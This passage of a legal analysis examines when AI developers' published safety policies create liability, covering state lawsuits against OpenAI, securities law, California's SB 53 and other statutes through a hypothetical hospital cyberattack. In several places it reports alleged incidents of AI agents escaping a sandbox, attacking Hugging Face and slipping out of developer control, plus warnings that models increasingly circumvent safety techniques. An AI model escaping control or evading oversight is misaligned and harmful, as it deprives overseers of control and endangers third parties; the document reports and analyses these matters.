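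It is hard to prove that a company never intended to keep a promise. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the Supreme Court of California required more evidence than the defendant's failure to perform. A plaintiff suing an AI developer might look for a budget that never included the outside reviewer promised in the safety policy, or an email, sent before the policy was published, in which staff agreed to ignore its requirement for a second week of testing.

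If the company meant its promise and later changed its mind, the usual remedy is in contract law. A published policy is rarely a contract by itself, because readers give nothing in return for it, but a customer can insist on writing it into a sales agreement. Courts may also enforce a promise without a contract if someone foreseeably relied on it and refusing to enforce it would be unjust. A developer that decides to stop testing after four days but leaves a promise of two weeks on its website also misstates its plans to every new customer.

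Lawyers call a statement puffery when it is too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), the Fifth Circuit held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when advertisements compared the two chains' sauce and dough. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably puffery by itself but might likewise become a factual claim beside a description of the company's tests.

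The wording of a policy doesn't reveal whether the company was honest, but it does affect what a plaintiff has to prove:

| Statement | Kind | What could make it wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments | "Meeting" is a present fact, "working towards" a goal | The company knew it was not meeting a commitment it described as met |
| Google DeepMind's protocols "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable, thoroughly tested" | Present fact, in vague terms | The company released an advanced model after very little testing |
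| Anthropic "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Promise | The company never planned to publish on that schedule |
| OpenAI "won't deploy" certain models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Promise that depends on judgment | The company never planned to wait for safeguards it considered sufficient |
| Anthropic's policy reflects "what we believe best practices should be" | Opinion | The company believed something else |
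| Safety is "core to our mission" at OpenAI | Praise | Probably nothing, unless specific claims nearby give it a factual meaning |

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not a false statement of fact just because it is wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company hides how weak its basis is, for example by saying it believes its conduct is lawful when it has not consulted a lawyer. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" while its own testers disagreed could be misleading in the same way.

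A developer might also argue that its policy contributes to public debate about AI, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to potential buyers. Under that ruling, a chief executive's essay on what legislators should do would have strong protection, but a factual claim about how the company tests its models might not.

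### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint includes negligence and product-defect claims, but its first four counts allege violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that statute, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida therefore doesn't have to prove that any resident read OpenAI's safety pages and believed them.

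Florida's fraud count depends on reliance. In it, the state cites OpenAI's line about its mission and an advertisement that said "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The advertisement is easier to test, because "by default" describes how the product works before anyone changes a setting. OpenAI could reply that "helps" promises only some protection. The state also alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" would support negligence, but fraud normally requires knowledge or recklessness.

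The complaint also describes a pledge to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might turn against people. Florida alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on old chips. But the percentages may be shares of different totals. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. If its computing power later grew tenfold, 20% of the earlier amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also argue that few parents chose ChatGPT because of this pledge. The pledge may be more useful to Florida as evidence that OpenAI's general talk of safety was insincere.

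The allegation closest to the hospital's case is about GPT-4o. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the model's launch to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and ignored safety staff who wanted more time. The state also says the Preparedness Framework required extensive expert evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. But the state paraphrases the framework without quoting it, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk. A court would need the framework's 2024 text to decide whether the company had broken a promise.

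Florida wants damages, an order against further misrepresentation, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In September, it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. When Florida first sued, Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying "we're committed to getting this right".

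On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, the computing pledge, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings may be the most useful of these in court, because a parent could easily rely on one when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

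*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and that some want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models align with human values. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

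OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to a claim that OpenAI did nothing for teenagers, but a weaker one to a claim about what it told parents before those controls existed.

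California's suit, filed in November, is about a more specific assurance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, agents running on such models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If OpenAI did give that assurance, it was a statement about how the company was operating at the time, and records of who was watching the agents could show whether it was true. California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. (A separate California statute bans some false statements about catastrophic AI risk.)

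Some of the states' proposed remedies go well beyond correcting false statements. A court that finds an advertisement deceptive would normally order the company to stop running it, pay penalties and perhaps compensate buyers. Stopping the company from training a new kind of model requires a different justification, such as an unfair practice or a public danger. The states have also pleaded such theories, so a ruling that OpenAI's words were puffery would not end the cases. The cases could also settle before any such ruling. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

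### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The companies' safety policies could be relevant to the inquiry even if they are not its subject.

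The FTC can act against deceptive statements without proving that the company meant to deceive or that a particular customer relied on them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. An AI developer's voluntary promise could become a legal obligation in the same way. Private plaintiffs can't enforce the FTC Act, so the hospital could not use it.

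### What investors must prove

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements that affect people who buy or sell shares. An investor must prove several things:

- The statement was materially false or misleading, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered the truth important.
- The company intended to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth.
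- The investor relied on the statement, and lost money because of what it concealed.

Buyers of widely traded shares can sometimes sue over a misleading statement they never read. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court let courts presume that the market price reflects important public statements, so someone who relies on the price relies on them indirectly. The company can try to rebut this presumption. Investors in a private company usually can't use it, so they would need evidence that they had seen the safety policy or heard about it.

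The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. It sued SolarWinds, a software company, after Russian hackers used its product to get into customers' systems. SolarWinds had published a Security Statement on its website that said it limited employees' access to its systems and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had unnecessary administrator rights and that one password was "solarwinds123".

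In *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC pursue fraud claims against SolarWinds and its head of security over the Security Statement on the company's website. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's commitment to security in general terms. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

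*Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019) shows that a company's statements about compliance can be too vague to support a suit by investors. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". In January 2016, regulators stopped it from enrolling new members in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit because it thought the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. It called those in Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example" of puffery.

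A developer that writes "we have established a framework for assessing severe risks" is in much the same position as Cigna, while one that writes "we test each model for two weeks, and an outside reviewer checks the results" is closer to SolarWinds. The phrase "thoroughly tested" falls somewhere between the two, and a court would probably consider the surrounding text and how little testing the company had done.

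### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share offering. The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

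Such warnings mainly protect predictions. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), investors had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino after reading that its owners believed it would earn enough to repay the debt. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because the prospectus also contained detailed warnings about why the casino might not earn enough. Congress later created a statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the older judge-made rule.

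A warning does not excuse a false statement about the present, and it can itself mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. Anthropic's words "have been" help it avoid this problem, but they might still be too general if the company knew of a particular failure that investors would consider serious. Engelmayer was more forgiving in the SolarWinds case, holding that the company's general warnings about cyberattacks were adequate.

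The warning about incomplete safeguards also has little to do with whether Anthropic keeps its procedural promises. It covers the possibility that a company builds every safeguard it promised and still suffers an attack, but it wouldn't cover a false claim that Anthropic had completed an external review. Accuracy is especially important in a prospectus, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the issuer over a material misstatement without proving intent, and usually without proving that they read it.

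A warning to investors does not bind someone injured by a model, who could offer it as evidence that Anthropic knew its safeguards could fail. A state could also compare the prospectus with the company's marketing. If a developer told investors that its safeguards were incomplete but assured customers that they reliably prevented misuse, the prospectus would be good evidence that it knew its claim to customers was too strong.

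### Who could sue over the hospital developer's promise

The developer's promise about testing and outside review is too specific to be puffery. Whether it was a misrepresentation depends on the records. If the finance department had refused to pay for outside reviews before the policy came out, the developer may never have intended to keep its promise. If managers dropped the review only when the launch date approached, they broke a promise the developer had meant to keep. And if the launch announcement said the model had "completed our full safety process", the developer made a false statement of fact, even if it had meant to follow the policy when it published it.

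Several parties could sue even though the hospital had never read any of this:

| Who might sue | Main claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that skipped its own tests because of the policy | Fraud, negligent misrepresentation or breach of contract | Proving that it relied on the policy |
| A shareholder | Securities fraud | Proving intent and a loss caused by the false statement |
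| A state attorney general | Deceptive business practices | Showing that the policy was likely to mislead consumers |
| A rival that really does test for two weeks | False advertising under the federal Lanham Act | Showing that the policy was advertising and cost it sales |

The shareholder must separate the losses caused by the attack from the losses caused by the lie. Suppose the developer's shares fall 12% when news of the attack breaks, and another 5% a week later when a newspaper publishes the memo. The second fall is easier to connect to the broken promise, because investors might have sold after the attack even if the developer had completed every test.

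The state's claim could be expensive. California allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law, and in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) the state's highest court counted violations by the number of people who received the misrepresentations. If the developer had made its false claim to 10,000 customers in California, the maximum would be:

10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

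A judge could award much less, and the hospital would receive none of it. The state could also ask for an order barring the developer from repeating the claim, but the developer could comply by changing "two weeks" to "four days". The correction would help customers who want a better-tested model, but it would do little for the next hospital, which has no say in which model an attacker uses.

The victim of an attack can sometimes sue over a misrepresentation that someone else relied on. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had written glowing references for a school administrator despite allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct. A 13-year-old girl said he later assaulted her at his new school. She had never seen the references, but the Supreme Court of California let her sue the former employers for misrepresentation because the new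 employer had allegedly relied on the references and the danger to students was foreseeable.

A patient injured in the attack could make a similar argument if the cloud company had offered the model because of the developer's false claim about testing. The patient would have to show that the cloud company would otherwise have tested the model itself or refused to offer it, and that this would probably have prevented the attack. The hospital would find it harder to use this argument for its own losses, because *Randi W.* was about physical injury to people, but the hospital lost equipment and revenue.

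## Statutes that give a company's policy legal force

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer writes most of its own rules, but the state can fine it for breaking them. A promise that would once have been voluntary can therefore become a legal duty, though only for some developers and some dangers.

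### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its most demanding duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as enacted.

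A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, and risks from models it uses internally. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but it can probably comply by writing that it will hire them when it sees a need. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

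Under SB 53, the company can change its rules without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the hospital case could have cut its promised testing from two weeks to four days by publishing a revised framework and a justification. Instead, it recorded an exception in an internal memo, and SB 53 has no provision for private exceptions.

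A developer might also change its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and publish the change three weeks later. The developer would argue that the 30-day period allows this. The state would argue that a developer must comply with its published framework, so the old version still applied on Tuesday. Both readings are consistent with the statute's text.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply.

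Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If a court counted the skipped testing and the skipped review as two violations, the hospital's developer would owe at most $2 million, exactly what it saved by skipping them. Suppose it had expected a one-in-four chance that the state would sue and win the full amount:

0.25 × $2 million = $500,000

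A developer that considered only the fine would have skipped the steps, so its possible liability to victims still matters a great deal.

SB 53 does not give victims a right to sue for damages, but it leaves their existing claims intact. Its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Following a framework is therefore no defence to negligence, and a plaintiff can still offer a breach of the framework as evidence.

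The hospital could also sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers people who have lost money or property because of business practices that break other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a claim based on a federal banking statute, although Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that statute. But private plaintiffs can get only restitution and injunctions under the unfair competition law, so the hospital could not recover its $50 million.

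### Which promises SB 53 covers

The hospital first has to show that the promise about testing is part of the framework. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In the hospital case, a person directed the attack, and the loss was $50 million. If the developer promised two weeks of testing only for ordinary cybercrime, it could argue that the promise was not part of its framework, even if both appeared in the same document.

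Companies can also put their legally binding promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A plaintiff who finds a firm promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would have to show that the compliance framework incorporates it, or that Anthropic in practice uses both documents as its framework.

The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The duty mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, except during tests meant to provoke deception. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted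 losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents and had publicly disclosed only 27. Most of those incidents may also have fallen outside the reporting duty. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Plaintiffs can use SB 53 in some ways even when no one has violated it. The legislature found that major developers had already established the publication and use of frameworks "as an industry best practice". The hospital could cite this finding to show that careful developers have frameworks, but not to show that they test for two weeks. The law also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, so a plaintiff's lawyer can request that version in discovery.

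### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments bring the act close to SB 53. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

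New York, unlike California, gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could use that power to specify more precisely what a framework must contain. A company that broke its framework might then also be breaking a standard set by a public body, which would make the breach more useful to an injured person in a lawsuit.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, reports that the bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028, and contained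 no private right to sue. The audits could still matter in private lawsuits, because if an auditor found that a developer had skipped its own tests, someone harmed later could cite the finding to show when the developer was warned.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, and its safety chapter describes one way to meet this legal duty. A provider that signs the chapter commits to writing a safety framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

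The code leaves a company less freedom than SB 53 does. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the act's duties in some other way.

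The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

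Injured people can still sue a company that follows the code. Showing that a company broke the code does not automatically help their case, because the presumption of defect in the EU Product Liability Directive depends on the breach of a mandatory safety requirement. A European claimant would do better to argue that the company broke the AI Act itself, and use the code to show what compliance normally involves.

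### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The nonprofit said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the framework requires those safeguards only when a model can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that this model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for such independence and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

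A court would have to decide how to interpret an unclear rule that the defendant wrote for itself. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. But they tend to interpret unclear penalty provisions in favour of the defendant. The first approach suits SB 53 better, since a developer could otherwise escape its own rules by writing them vaguely. That approach would be harsh, though, on a company whose interpretation was reasonable and known to its staff before the model's release.

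OpenAI also said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its framework, the good-faith exception would protect that statement but would not excuse the missing safeguards.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September. By then, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which said OpenAI would give each new model a risk tier in the four categories that the EU code requires. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that no tiers appeared in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. It replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

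That reply is more convincing for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity risk as Critical, so the state would have to explain why the missing tier number mattered. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If OpenAI assigned tiers for that risk and kept them private, it may have followed its framework but failed to publish the summary that SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, it probably broke the framework too. OpenAI's internal records would show whether it assigned them.

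No court had ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also alleges in its November complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

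OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the California attorney general's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### Whether breaking a framework is negligence per se

Negligence per se is the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach of the standard of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required. Judge Cardozo wrote for New York's highest court that the unexcused omission of the lights was negligence in itself, and that the jury could not find driving without them reasonable.

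A court applies the rule only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to keep sheep in the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals.

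In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code. The defendant can rebut it by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The presumption applies in an ordinary negligence claim, so the hospital could try to use it even though SB 53 gives the hospital no right to sue.

The hospital would have difficulty arguing that a breach is automatically negligent, because no legislator decided that AI developers should test for two weeks. In Cardozo's case, the court deferred to the legislature's decision that vehicles needed lights. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own rules but lets them choose most of the content. If a breach were automatically negligent, a developer that promised fourteen days of testing and did ten would be found negligent even if jurors thought ten days was enough.

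The hospital could answer that other laws bind companies to standards they drafted themselves. The manufacturer of a high-risk medical device proposes specifications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and must build the device to them once the FDA approves them. In *Bausch v. Stryker Corp.* (2010), the Seventh Circuit let a patient sue over a hip implant that its maker had allegedly produced in violation of federal requirements. But the FDA reviews the specifications before approving them, while California doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's framework.

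California's treatment of police manuals is a closer analogy to AI companies' safety policies. In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), a police officer had shot a fleeing burglary suspect, and the police department's manual restricted the use of guns. The Supreme Court of California treated the manual as a regulation, so violating it raised the presumption of negligence. The legislature then added section 669.1 to the Evidence Code, which says that a public body's manual or policy triggers the presumption only if the government has formally adopted it as a statute, ordinance or regulation. The section does not affect whether jurors may see the manual as evidence.

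Section 669.1 covers public bodies, not AI companies, but a developer could cite it as a sign that California's legislature does not want in-house rules to settle negligence cases. The hospital would reply that SB 53 is a statute and expressly requires the developer to comply with its framework. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a company's choice of fourteen days over ten should set the legal standard of care.

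The type of harm is also an obstacle for the hospital, as it was for the sheep's owner. SB 53 is about disasters, and a $50 million attack by a human criminal does not meet its definition of one. Suppose instead that a model attacked twenty hospitals on its own initiative and 60 patients died. Their families could argue that the legislature had exactly this kind of harm in mind. The developer would point to the legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency", which suggests that the law exists to inform the public, not to set a standard of care. The same sentence also says that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The families could cite that as a sign that the law is about safety as well, while the developer could respond that the law leaves due care to ordinary negligence law.

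On balance, courts will probably admit a breach of a framework as evidence and decline to presume negligence from it. The argument for a presumption is better where the legislature set the rule itself, as it did in requiring developers to report an imminent risk of death within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident. If a developer stayed silent and people died who could have been warned, the delay would break the legislature's own standard. (A legal duty to follow a framework also matters to directors, who may not knowingly let their company break the law.)

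### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act creates a safe harbour, a statutory rule that protects a defendant who has met stated conditions. It gives businesses a defence to tort claims that poor security led to a breach of personal information. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme must suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

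The defendant has to prove all this, so a policy that staff ignore gives no protection. Unlike SB 53, Ohio's rule relies on an outside framework for the policy's substance, so a company cannot set itself an easy standard and then claim protection for meeting it. In the example, the Ohio defence would help the hospital more than the developer. If the attacker had stolen patient records and the patients sued the hospital for poor security, the hospital might defend itself with its own written programme.

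Connecticut offers a weaker incentive. Its 2021 statute protects businesses with a similar programme only from punitive damages in data breach cases. A business that made a serious effort avoids extra punishment, but plaintiffs can still recover their losses. The Eighth Circuit made a similar distinction between compensatory and punitive damages in *Drabik*, the nail-gun case.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk framework. A defendant qualifies if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one. It can also qualify by discovering the violation through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. These defences apply only to the act's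 own prohibitions, such as the ban on intentionally designing an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so its defences would not defeat the hospital's negligence claim.

The act also presumes that a defendant used the required reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. Such a presumption can protect a defendant less than it appears to, as a product liability case against Toyota shows. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design risk if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

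In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), two children suffered serious head injuries when another vehicle hit their family's Lexus from behind and the front seats collapsed onto them. Toyota relied on the federal standard for seat strength. An appeals court in Dallas held that the family had presented enough evidence that the standard was inadequate, so the presumption did not protect Toyota from liability. An AI developer with a similar presumption would face the same argument, and a standard the company had written itself would be easier to criticise than one from a federal agency.

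### Bills that would protect developers who publish

Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would go much further than these laws. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

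The bill would remove liability for negligence in the largest accidents but not in smaller ones. The hospital could still sue for negligence over its $50 million loss, but the victims of an attack a hundred times worse would have to prove recklessness. Supporters of such limits can argue that one catastrophic judgment could bankrupt a useful company, and that published reports help everyone prepare. But developers most need a reason to prevent the largest accidents, because they cannot pay for all the harm anyway. Requiring publication is also a weak condition, since a company can publish a good plan and follow it carelessly.

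PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics called the bill unusually permissive. The bill went to a Senate committee on 18 February 2026, and the committee had until 24 April to act on it. In July, Illinois instead enacted a law that provides for yearly audits.

Under California's SB 813, a bill from 2025, the state would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers that met them. Certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Fathom, an AI policy group, promoted the idea as a way to use technical expertise that governments lack. Critics worried that certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. In April 2025, a Senate committee voted 10–0 to send the bill to the Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*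 (2025).

At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work and an error harms a client. In return, a developer would have to publish its behaviour specification and a model card describing how the model performs, and keep both up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively endorsed the bill but pointed out that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting ordinary liability. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

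The conditions in these laws and bills affect how much a safety policy is worth to a developer in court:

| Law or bill | What the company must do | Protection | Use to the hospital's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act | Follow a written programme based on a recognised framework | Defence to data breach claims in tort | None, unless the claim is about its own handling of personal data |
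| Texas AI act | Find its own violation, for example through testing | Defence to the state's claims under the act | None in a private suit |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports | No liability for critical harms without intent or recklessness | None, because the loss is too small |
| California SB 813 | Obtain certification from an approved body | Defence to injury and property claims | Some for damaged equipment, if it was certified |
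| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card and specification | Protection when a professional's use of AI harms a client | None, because the user was a criminal |

Of the three bills, SB 813 is best designed to encourage care, because someone other than the developer decides whether the developer's precautions are good enough. It would work only if certifiers checked what developers did and could withdraw a certificate. In the hospital case, a certifier that required two weeks of testing should have noticed that the developer stopped testing after four days.

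### Whether federal law overrides these rules

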